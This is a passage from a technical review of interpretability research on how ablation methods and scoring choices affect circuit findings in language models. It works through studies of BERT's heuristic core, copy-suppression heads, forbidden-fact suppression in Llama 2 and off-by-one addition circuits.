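| Remove connections instead of whole heads | Much higher score | Higher with mean values, lower with resampled ones |
| Use resampled instead of mean values | Lower, clearly so only when removing heads | Much lower when removing connections |
| Keep the circuit only at its specified positions | Higher | Much lower |

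Resampled values gave lower scores than mean values for both circuits, though the size of the drop varied. Each of the other two changes could raise one circuit's score and lower the other's, so no fixed adjustment can correct for the method. The low docstring scores at specified positions suggest that the circuit's heads also matter at other positions.

In a third case, the choice of replacement value changed the score from chance to zero. Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, had to choose which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. With resample ablation it was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit alone also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original study, whose aim was to find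 where the model recalls the sport, not to isolate a complete circuit.

The score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. The average margins are equal, so faithfulness is 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first, and the other order gives substantially higher scores on their circuit. On some prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. The 87% therefore averages over prompts on which the circuit often behaves quite differently from the model.

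### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For the indirect-object sentence, zero ablation would reveal the mechanism that recognises that a name should come next, which a researcher might want to include. A researcher who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name should use mean ablation over similar sentences, which all call for a name.

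They illustrate the claim with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the tokens' positions to an attention head. These positions are the same for every input, so resampling the connection has no effect, but zeroing it breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

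An earlier study by Conmy and colleagues counted this connection as part of the true circuit and judged three search algorithms by whether they found it. The algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, so they could not have detected the connection, and they appeared to perform poorly. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match resample ablation and changed two of the algorithms to work on connections. All three algorithms then recovered the redefined circuit perfectly.

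Readers who discussed the paper online objected that it makes the choice of ablation sound more arbitrary than it is. They argued that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. For example, someone who asks what it would take to build the behaviour from scratch needs zero ablation. The researchers replied that they had been trying to make the same point. The dispute is mostly about wording, and both sides would require researchers to state their question before reporting a score.

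Mean ablation and resampling over many inputs are different operations, although another objection was that the first only approximates the second with less compute. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once, while repeated resampling runs the model on each activation and averages the results. Mean ablation is also useful in its own right because a single resampled activation pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer, as in the sports example.

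A third comment corrected the paper's example. A description of "mean ablation" has to specify the reference inputs, because an average over ordinary web text would remove the expectation of a name much as zero ablation does. The researchers agreed that their wording was imprecise.

### Different circuits for the same computation

If the method partly determines which circuit a researcher finds, two different circuits may reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the frequency of the words in a task while keeping the task the same. The model saw five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and had to produce the target. All the words in a sequence came from one of four frequency bands or from a control set that mixed the bands.

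A search algorithm called ACDC replaces one connection at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt and discards the connection if the output barely changes. Three runs for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. Circuits from the same word-frequency band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models, rare words gave larger circuits. Taken alone, these differences would suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

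Further tests did not support this. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit and added them to the core that all five conditions shared. The added connections improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. Without the core, they produced no correct answers, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

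The connections unique to one band came disproportionately from heads that attend diffusely or mostly to the start of the text. These heads improved copying in every band, although attending to the start of the text doesn't help find the target. The heads known to copy, such as induction heads, were mostly in the shared core. The ablation-based search therefore put both kinds of head in the same circuit.

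How a circuit is scored can hide how incomplete it is. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Under this rule, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the model. Keeping only the selected connections lowered the range to between 0.12 and 0.62. The biggest model had the largest difference, 0.85.

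A control experiment makes the negative result more credible. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the main study's analysis detected the difference. The main study could still have missed very small effects, differences between token positions, or differences between features inside a component.

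The evidence that the circuits largely do the same thing is strong, but the explanation for the remaining difference is weaker. Connections unique to a band helped that band slightly more than the others. The study attributes this advantage to resample ablation because the advantage was not statistically significant under zero or mean ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, so there was little to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was about 0.05 to 0.07, larger than the 0.02 to 0.03 under resampling, though less certain statistically.

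### Accuracy, margins and loss

Accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero. If removing a component reduces the margin from 5 to 0.5, the component appears to do nothing, but if removing it reduces the margin from 0.1 to −0.1, it appears essential. Accuracy also can't distinguish a narrow failure from a decisive one. In the toy model, removing either the modulator or the computation lowers accuracy to 50%, but the margins on agreement and conflict inputs are 4 and −2 without the modulator and 0.3 and −0.3 without the computation.

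A margin that grows on some inputs and becomes strongly negative on others suggests that the ablation released a competing process. If the model already answered the first group correctly, accuracy won't show the growth. Researchers should report margins separately for agreement and conflict inputs, because the changes can cancel out in an average over both.

Margins can also miss changes because they compare only two answers. If an ablation makes the model favour a third word, the margin between Mary and John may stay the same. The loss that Li and Janson use avoids this problem by comparing all of the model's probabilities before and after the ablation.

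That loss measures distance from the intact model's predictions, not from the right answers. Li and Janson defend this choice partly because a model may do worse on one task in order to do better on others. A score based on right answers could then favour a circuit that leaves out the mechanisms responsible for this compromise, even though they affect the model's behaviour. The drawback is that removing a component that was suppressing the right answer increases the loss just as removing a helpful one does, so the loss can identify components that matter but not whether they help or hinder the right answer.

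### Errors that make a modulator look like the computation

Some of these problems mainly make results less reliable. An average over too few reference prompts contains accidental details of those prompts. Repeated searches select different connections, and a few prompts with tiny margins can dominate an average of percentages. These errors can change a score a lot, but they don't particularly favour modulators. More prompts and repeated runs will reduce or expose them.

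If a component modulates heuristics with a constant output, zero ablation lowers the score every time. Testing on more data therefore doesn't correct the false conclusion that the component implements the capability, but makes it look well replicated. Relying on accuracy makes the error harder to notice, because accuracy hides the growth in margins that would have suggested the ablation released a heuristic.

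Resampling can mislead in the same way if the prompts differ in more than the answer. The indirect-object data contains several sentence templates, so a random replacement may come from a sentence with different words at nearly every position. A component that adjusts a heuristic to the form of the sentence would then have the wrong setting, so it would seem to help identify the name. Closely matched prompts avoid this, but Li and Janson point out that many tasks don't allow them. For instance, adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position.

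Removing whole components creates another ambiguity. An attention head might pass information about the answer to one later component and regulate a heuristic through another. Removing the head breaks both connections, so the result doesn't show which one the score depends on. Testing each connection separately can show this.

A sensible check on any claim from zero ablation is to repeat the ablation with the mean or the optimal constant. If the damage disappears, the network needed the component's usual output but not its variation, which is strong evidence against an implementing role on those inputs, unless other components compensated for the loss. If the damage remains, premise 2 is better supported, although the researcher still has to rule out coding errors and compare the result with that of removing random heads. Premise 4 remains open even then, because a modulator that responds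 to the input also varies, and removing that variation can do damage under every method.

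## Models in which shortcuts and their corrections share components

In the toy models, the heuristic and the computation were separate terms, so a researcher could remove either one and leave the other intact. Trained networks don't always separate the two. If the procedure that corrects a shortcut uses the shortcut's output as input, removing the shortcut also disables the correction.

### The heuristic core

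Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found signs of this arrangement in BERT. They trained the model on MNLI, the standard entailment data, and tested it on HANS, the set of conflict inputs that McCoy and colleagues built. BERT learned the ordinary task early and improved on HANS only much later in training. By the end, its accuracy was 83.3% on MNLI but varied widely between types of conflict input. Three of the types were:

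- **Swapped roles:** "The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor" (86.7% accuracy).
- **Clause after "if":** "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The actor ran" (33.0%).
- **Clause after a verb:** "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not entail "The tourists shouted" (33.4%).

Bhaskar and colleagues then searched for smaller networks inside the trained one. They selected which attention heads and MLP layers to keep and mean-ablated the rest, aiming to match the full model's predictions. They ran the search 12 times with different random seeds. With half the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on clauses after "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork scored 41.4% on swapped roles and 18.0% on "if" clauses, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%.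 With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but got almost no conflict inputs right.

All 12 subnetworks would therefore have passed a sufficiency test on MNLI alone, even though they behave very differently on HANS. The best score on "if" clauses was also well above the full model's 33.0%, so some of the removed heads had been pushing the full model towards the wrong answer.

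Nine of BERT's 144 heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that followed the heuristic almost all the time. Four of the nine mainly attend between words that occur in both sentences, and most of the others attend to a neighbouring word or to the token that separates the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core.

For several of the core's heads, removal lowered accuracy on conflict inputs. If the core only computed the shortcut, removing them should have raised it. In the table, head 4.0 means head 0 of layer 4, and all figures are accuracies.

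| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | Swapped roles | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| 2.5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| 3.7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| 4.0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| 10.10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
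| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing head 4.0 hardly affects MNLI accuracy but nearly halves accuracy on swapped roles. All the subnetworks that fail on these sentences also contain this head, so it can't work out who advised whom by itself, which the ablation result alone wouldn't reveal. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the core computes simple features, such as word overlap, and that other heads build on them to reach the right answer. Removing three core heads together lowers accuracy on swapped roles by 83.1 points, more than the 75.8-point total from removing each one separately.

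Accuracy of 3.6% also means that the damaged model says "entails" almost every time. It is odd that a model should follow the overlap rule so closely after losing heads that appear to detect overlap. An invented equation shows how this could happen:

E = 1 + 2·o − 4·o·r

The model answers "entails" if E is positive. The signal o is 1 when the sentences contain the same words, and r is 1 when a later head detects that the roles have changed. The constant 1 stands for other evidence, such as a shared topic.

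| Intervention | E when the roles are the same | E when the roles are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 |
| Remove the overlap signal (o = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the role check (r = 0) | 3 | 3 |

Either removal makes the model output "entails" for both pairs. Deleting the heuristic from the earlier toy model left a computation that answered correctly, but deleting it here makes the model less accurate, because the correction works only when the overlap signal is present. For the same reason, Bhaskar and colleagues warn that researchers can't make BERT more robust by ablating the heuristic core.

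The core heads' contribution is less certain. Matching repeated words supports the shortcut, but it is also a sensible first step in comparing who did what in two sentences. If the heads pass on which positions match, not just that a match exists, they carry part of the information that determines the answer. Attention patterns and accuracy after ablation can't show whether they do this. The nine heads also differ. Removing head 10.10 improved accuracy on both kinds of clause, as expected of a head that supports a shortcut.

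A BERT model trained to recognise paraphrased questions gave a similar result. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them were also in the entailment core. Removing head 4.0 lowered accuracy on conflict inputs from 14.8% to 3.3%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by only one point. The effects in RoBERTa, a related model, were smaller but followed the same pattern. Results for GPT-2 small were less consistent. Removing some shared heads raised accuracy on "if" clauses by up to 10 points, while removing others lowered it by up to 13. Bhaskar and colleagues caution that much larger models may behave differently.

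### Competing subnetworks

Research on small arithmetic tasks suggested a different explanation for late generalisation. Some networks memorise their training data and, much later, suddenly start to solve new examples, a pattern researchers call grokking. On one account, separate subnetworks compete during training, and a small one that generalises eventually displaces a large one that memorises.

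Bhaskar and colleagues' results for BERT don't match two predictions of this account. The first is that subnetworks that generalise should share few components with those that don't. Nine heads were common to all 12 subnetworks of the smallest size, whereas the expected number would have been less than 0.0001 if each subnetwork had kept its heads at random. The same nine heads were also in place just before BERT began to improve on HANS. The second prediction is that the network should need fewer components once it generalises. As BERT improved on HANS, the smallest subnetwork that could match its HANS accuracy grew sharply, while the one needed for MNLI stayed about the same size.

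In other cases, the algorithms are separate, and ablation can help tell them apart. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with different starting weights to sort lists of integers, usually 16 at a time. Each model had two attention layers with one head each, and all of them learned to sort perfectly at that length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, nearly all the models either still sorted every list or sorted almost none. The models that needed this layer also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while the others failed on longer lists.

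A longer list drawn from the same range of integers has smaller gaps between neighbouring values. Models that didn't use the second attention layer couldn't sort consecutive integers, where every gap is 1, even in short lists. Most models that relied on the second layer, however, seem to have used it for larger gaps. When it was removed, their predictions remained perfect wherever the next integer was one higher. They scored near zero because they made errors at larger gaps, and a single error makes the whole list count as wrong. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer specialises in small gaps and the second in large ones.

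The researchers tested this by forcing each layer to attend to a number they chose. Redirecting the second layer almost always changed the model's output to the chosen number, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first layer's direct contribution had less effect as the gap grew. At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to guide the second. When the researchers changed which number the first layer attended to, the second usually focused somewhere between the current number and that target. So even in a model that has learned the general algorithm, one component builds on another's output, much as in BERT.

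A model that relies on its second layer has not necessarily learned a more general procedure. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained models to find the smallest number in a list, those that relied on the second layer did worse on longer lists than those that didn't. On a third task, making up a sum from coins, models that relied on the layer generalised better, but less consistently than in sorting. Ablation identified which models relied on the layer, but only the tests on longer lists showed which group generalised.

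### A shortcut and an algorithm in one matrix

Two procedures can also share a single attention head. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task in which a trigger token occurs twice. The model has to output whatever followed the trigger the first time, which is what an induction head does. In each training sequence, however, the same number of filler tokens came before each trigger, so the model could also find the answer from the second trigger's position. With three filler tokens before each trigger, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer at position 5.

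For a simplified one-layer transformer, Kawata and colleagues derived the matrix that determines attention after a single large training step. Leaving out some cross terms, it is a sum:

attention matrix ∝ positional shortcut + induction head

The shortcut links position 9 to position 5. The induction part links the trigger to any token that comes right after the same trigger. During training, both select the same token. They select different tokens only if the numbers of filler tokens differ, and then the stronger one determines the output.

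The variety of the training data affects which is stronger. Each filler length ℓ produces its own positional link, while the induction part is the same for every length and accumulates. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with length ℓ, the strongest positional link compared with the induction part is approximately

R = max[ q(ℓ)/ℓ ] / Σ[ q(ℓ)/ℓ ]

If ℓ is always 3, R is 1. If ℓ takes each value from 3 to 8 equally often, R is 0.33/1.22, or about 0.27. More possible triggers weaken the induction part because each trigger appears less often. Kawata and colleagues proved that the model generalises when R is below a threshold roughly inversely proportional to the number of triggers.

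Removing the whole head would destroy both procedures, so the loss of accuracy on training-like sequences wouldn't show which one the model had been using. Kawata and colleagues distinguished the two by changing the numbers of filler tokens. Models trained on sequences with little variety in length then often output the token at the position where the answer would have been if the numbers were equal. These errors became rarer as the training lengths became more varied. The proof covers only the simplified model, but a three-layer transformer with ordinary training changed in a similar way, though more gradually.

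### Syllogisms and belief bias

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied a circuit in GPT-2 medium that works partly by correcting a mistake. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model should answer C. Some of its attention heads favour B, because B followed "All A are" earlier. Head 11.10 counteracts this by attending to the second B and writing a signal against B. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the sentence.

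Head 11.10 carries information about the argument, since it suppresses whichever letter links the two premises. It raises the margin between C and B only by lowering B, and does not identify C. Ablating the head therefore can't show whether the model no longer represents the conclusion or still represents it but now repeats the first premise.

On arguments with letters, mean ablation showed that the circuit was necessary and sufficient. When Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words, the circuit was still necessary, and it recovered much of the model's performance on arguments with true premises. It was not sufficient for arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are".

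Kim and colleagues attribute this to belief bias, the influence of world knowledge on the conclusion the model draws. They think heads outside the circuit carry this knowledge and contaminate the reasoning. For further evidence, they changed the subject of the argument ("pilots" in the example), which shouldn't affect the choice between "blond" and "people". The average change in the margin was 0.00 with letters, but with words the margin fell by 0.66 on average, though the effect varied a great deal between arguments.

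This is good evidence that irrelevant words influence the answer, but the ablation result fits the contamination idea less well. If the heads outside the circuit only interfered with sound reasoning, removing them should have improved performance on false premises. The circuit alone did worse than the full model, so the outside heads helped on balance. They may carry both the bias and information the model needs to process ordinary words, so removing them would damage both.

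Kim and colleagues also tested their circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. It was necessary and sufficient for the four on which GPT-2 medium scored at least 60%. It also passed both tests for a form called Darii, although the model's accuracy on that form was 43% and its average margin was not positive. Tests of necessity and sufficiency compare a circuit with the full model, so a circuit can pass them by reproducing the model's errors.

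### Heads that respond to content or to structure

The same difficulty affects attempts to sort heads into those that reason abstractly and those that match patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and 46 language models short everyday problems, such as where a painting is after a person south of it turns around. People and models made similar mistakes, often because of details that should not matter. For instance, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on a table gets colder when someone turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

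To look for the source of these effects, Studdiford and Lupyan patched the attention heads of gemma-4-12b, an open model from Google, one at a time. Some patches used an activation from a prompt with a different relation, such as "South of" instead of "North of", which should change the answer. Others used an activation from a prompt with a different object, such as a mountain instead of a painting, which should not change it. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if the first kind of patch affected the output more, and content-sensitive if the second did.

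They then zero-ablated the most sensitive heads. The correlation between the model's answers and people's accuracy fell quickly as they removed content-sensitive heads. It fell less when they removed abstraction-sensitive heads than when they removed random heads. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models give human-like answers because they match patterns, but acknowledge that the models may also contain abstract representations of the world.

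The patching results support part of this conclusion, because they show that irrelevant details reach the answer through particular heads. The ablations are harder to interpret. A head that carries the identity of an object counts as content-sensitive, but an abstract procedure also needs this information. The content-sensitive heads were mostly in earlier layers, so zeroing them may have removed inputs that later heads use, as seems to have happened in BERT. The random heads came from anywhere else in the model, and choosing them from the same layers would have been a better control.

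The main outcome was how closely the model resembled people, who were right only 71% of the time. Removing content-sensitive heads also lowered the model's accuracy, but the statistical evidence for that effect was weaker. These heads may therefore produce human-like mistakes, support correct answers, or do both.

### An actor's name in film reviews

Sometimes a shortcut is separate enough for ablation to remove most of it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created a shortcut by inserting actors' names into film reviews, with one actor appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. GPT-2 learned the association even when the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy fell by an average of 33 points when test reviews contained the wrong actor's name.

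Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which follows the effect of an activation along chosen connections, to trace the shortcut to a few heads in the last two layers, mainly head 11.2. These heads attend to the actor's name and write a positive or negative label directly. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so information at the name's position can't reflect anything later in the review. They describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole text.

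They checked this by patching the circuit's activations from a review with the "negative" actor into the same review with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so other parts of the network must account for the rest.

Ablating the heads reduced the average loss from a misleading name from 30 points to 6. With the original actors' names, accuracy changed by less than one point. The effect was very different when the inserted name agreed with the review:

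| Name in the review | Change for positive reviews | Change for negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original actor | −0.3 points | +0.6 points |
| Misleading actor | +18.5 points | +30.2 points |
| Actor who matches the review | −8.3 points | −13.9 points |

A researcher who tested only reviews with matching actors would see accuracy fall and might conclude that these heads are used to judge the review. The other two rows rule this out. They also show why this ablation worked better than removing BERT's heuristic core would have. A model can judge a review without knowing which actor is in it, but it has to match the words in two sentences to compare who did what.

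### Option names without a single responsible head

Another shortcut based on names was spread across many heads. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that classifies a text by choosing from a list of options. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a description of when it applies. The model scores each option at a special token called a marker.

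Khan and colleagues created conflicts by moving each name onto another option's description, then counted how often the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description. A version of Laya that they had trained further did this on 66.9% of a sample of 320 questions.

No single head explained the shortcut. When Khan and colleagues ablated each of the 448 heads in turn, the largest reduction in the shortcut rate was 8.8 points. They also ranked the heads by how much they supported the shortcut and removed them in groups, testing on question types not used for the ranking. Removing the top ten lowered the shortcut rate from 75.0% to 66.9%. Removing the top 40 lowered it to 40.6%, but accuracy with the names in their original places also fell, from 90.3% to 74.7%. Removing 40 random heads lowered the two figures only to 70.0% and 89.0%. Many of the heads that read names evidently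 have other functions too.

Blocking particular connections was much more effective. When Khan and colleagues stopped each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, the shortcut rate on the full sample fell from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names was almost unchanged at 90.0%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options in the same layers had little effect. The shortcut and the model's other computations therefore share heads but depend on different connections.

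The descriptions compete with the names in those same layers. On question types not used in the selection, blocking information from the descriptions to the markers raised the shortcut rate from 75.0% to 90.6%. Accuracy with the original names fell only slightly, to 88.4%, because the names alone were usually enough. In an ordinary accuracy test, both kinds of information would have appeared nearly dispensable, although each strongly affects the answer when they conflict.

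The study covers one model architecture and uses synthetic questions labelled by other language models. Khan and colleagues wrote down predictions before their experiments, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong, including the prediction of where in the network the model reads names. Their main result is more convincing than this record might suggest, because it held on the question types they had not used to choose the layers.

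They also trained a version of Laya on examples with replaced or misplaced names, which taught it to rely on descriptions. On the full set of 951 questions, this version followed the misplaced name 10.9% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the version trained without such examples. But when Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' attention to descriptions in models trained this way, the shortcut returned on 56% to 58% of questions. The models could still use the names, but training had given the descriptions more weight.

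## Suppression, fallback and self-repair

When Khan and colleagues blocked Laya's access to the descriptions, the model went back to choosing by name. An ablation removes one component, but the result also depends on what the remaining components do. If the removed component was suppressing an answer, that answer gets stronger. If a simpler procedure is available, the network may fall back on it. Later components may also make up for the loss, which can make an important component look dispensable.

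### A head that suppresses copied words

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small includes negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name. On that task alone, they seem to do only harm. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10), on ordinary web text and found that it has one main function. In "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war", it works like this:

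1. Earlier layers predict "love", which has already occurred in the text.
2. At the word "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" because the model is currently predicting that word.
3. The head subtracts from the logit of "love", which can leave "war" in first place.

McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps in the head's weights, in a simplified single-token setting. For 95.72% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the earlier token that best matched a predicted token was that same token. For 84.70%, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. On real text, this was true in 78.24% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

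To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they restricted the head so that it could respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower those tokens' own logits.

share explained = 1 − D(stripped down) / D(removed)

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions. To measure D(removed), the researchers mean-ablated the head's direct contribution to the logits. The account explained 76.9% of the head's effect, but it does not explain what determines how strongly the head suppresses a word in a given context.

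Removing L10H7 can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the copied word is the right answer. The logits in this example are invented:

| Text | Right answer | Logits with L10H7 | Logits without L10H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All's fair in love and" | war | love 4, war 5 | love 6, war 5 |
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary 4, John 2 | Mary 6, John 2 |

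Without the head, the margin falls from 1 to −1 in the first sentence and rises from 2 to 4 in the second. The earlier layers make the same predictions either way.

Unlike the toy model's modulator, L10H7 responds to the input. If the right answer were John, the head would suppress John instead of Mary. A test that only checked whether the head's activation changes with the right answer would wrongly count it as implementing the task, because the test would miss that the head works against that answer.

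### Neurons that adjust confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two kinds of neuron that regulate how confident a model is. Entropy neurons, such as neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small, act largely through LayerNorm, the rescaling step just before the logits. Token frequency neurons change how closely the predictions match each token's frequency in general text. The study found that predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies when the model is less confident.

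Such a neuron can affect a score without changing any answers. Suppose the logits of two possible answers differ by 2, and a neuron causes LayerNorm to halve all the logits. The probability of the model's first choice falls from 88% to 73%. If that choice is right, the loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) rises from 0.13 to 0.31. If it is wrong, the loss falls from 2.13 to 1.31.

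Halving the logits therefore lowers the average loss if the model is right less than about 81% of the time, and raises it otherwise. Removing the neuron would look harmful on a hard test and helpful on an easy one, even though accuracy would not change on either.

### Forbidden answers in Llama 2

A model may also suppress an answer because of an instruction. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 to complete a fact truthfully in one word without using a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word could be the right answer, "California", or a wrong one, such as "Florida". Across their dataset, forbidding the right answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one.

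The researchers divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components (1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP layers and the initial embedding). They copied components' outputs from prompts that forbade the right answer into matching prompts that forbade a wrong one, and counted only the direct effect on the logits. Copying the 35 most important components (28 heads and seven MLP layers) was enough to suppress the right answer as strongly as the real prohibition did.

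These heads follow imperfect rules about what to suppress. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, Llama 2 answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions reduced that probability to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. Replacing one suppressor head's output with its output from the original prompt returned "California" to first place, with 37.3%.

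The model evidently still had the fact, because changing a head that suppresses answers partly restored it. The recovery was presumably incomplete because other heads were still suppressing the word. The head seems to hinder factual recall on this prompt, but the same kind of suppression helps the model follow its instructions when "California" really is forbidden.

### Facilitating, interfering and irrelevant heads

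*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) sorts all of a model's heads by their effect on a task. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjusts the gates to improve the model's predictions, leaving its weights unchanged. It does this once with slight pressure to keep heads and once with slight pressure to remove them.

| Class | Gate under pressure to keep heads | Gate under pressure to remove heads | Expected effect of ablation |
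|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Worse performance |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Better performance |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | No change |

Ablations in four Llama 3 models generally had the expected effects, but most heads did not keep the same role when the researchers repeated the fit with ten random seeds. On syntax problems in the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads scored as facilitating at least once, but only 1.4% did so every time. Similarly, 59.2% scored as interfering at least once, and 0.0% did so every time. At least 27.7% of heads must therefore have scored as facilitating in some runs and interfering in others. Roles were more stable in mathematics, where 25.3% of heads scored as facilitating every time.

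Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show what a head computes. A facilitating head might compute the answer, or it might suppress a heuristic that would otherwise override the answer.

They made some progress on this by fitting gates that preserve one version of a task and disable another. One version gave the model ten worked examples, and the other gave it a written instruction. In one test, the researchers fitted the gates on five other tasks and then asked the model to turn singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. The model could still form plurals, so the suppressed heads must have been important for using the instruction.

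The reverse test was less clear. Gates that disabled learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but they also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Some heads may help both to recognise the task and to carry it out.

### Off-by-one addition

Removing a component can also leave a model doing a different task perfectly. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave language models sums whose answers were all one too high. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the right continuation of "3+3=" is 7. With 16 examples, Gemma 2 9B got 86% of such sums right.

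Ye and colleagues used path patching to trace this behaviour to several groups of heads. In their account, one group detects that the answers in the examples differ from the ordinary sums. Six other heads, which they call function induction heads, retrieve this information at the final equals sign and write the change to make.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of these six heads with their outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered task fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Zero ablation and mean ablation gave the same result, but ablating six random heads had little effect.

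The three methods agree, but they are not fully independent tests. The mean came from 100 ordinary addition prompts, so two of the methods inserted activity from ordinary addition, which might have favoured the ordinary answer. Zero ablation inserts no such activity, so it is the most informative of the three here.

Even so, the result fits two explanations. The heads might add one to the sum, or they might only suppress the ordinary sum while another part of the network produces the altered one. In either case, the model would answer 6 again without the heads.

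To find out what the heads write, Ye and colleagues added their outputs to a prompt that didn't involve addition. After "2=2", the model should continue "3=" with 3. If the heads only switched off ordinary addition, there would be no reason for their outputs to favour 4. The researchers included three weaker heads as well as the original six, and the combined output of all nine did raise the logit of the next number up. Individual heads contributed different parts, where x is the number the model would normally give:

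| Head | Main effect |
|---|---|
| 39.7 | Raises x + 1 |
| 32.1 | Raises digits greater than x |
| 28.6 | Lowers x − 1 |
| 24.9 | Lowers x |

When the examples were off by a different amount, such as two too high or one too low, the effect of head 39.7 changed to match, while head 24.9 lowered x regardless of the amount. Head 24.9 therefore behaves much like an off switch for the ordinary answer, and head 39.7 carries information about which answer should replace it. Ablating all six heads together could not have revealed that the group does both.

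The researchers also converted the residual stream into logits after each layer. The results for ordinary and altered sums diverged clearly only after layer 25, which supports the idea that the model calculates the ordinary sum first and changes it later. The heads may specify the change without carrying it out. Ye and colleagues think later MLP layers may be involved but did not analyse them in detail.

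Their complete circuit recovered 78.4% of the difference between the two tasks, but on altered prompts it still favoured the ordinary answer on average. The average margin of the ordinary answer over the altered one was 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on altered prompts. The circuit alone had a margin of 0.56 on the altered prompts. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, which corresponds to a margin of about −0.3.

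The same heads take part in addition in base 8, where the digits go up only to 7. Some sums have the same digits as in ordinary base 10, while others need a correction to one or both digits. Ye and colleagues tested 100 sums of each kind:

| Correction needed | Right with the heads | Right without the heads |
|---|---|---|
| None, such as 60 + 16 = 76 | 93 | 100 |
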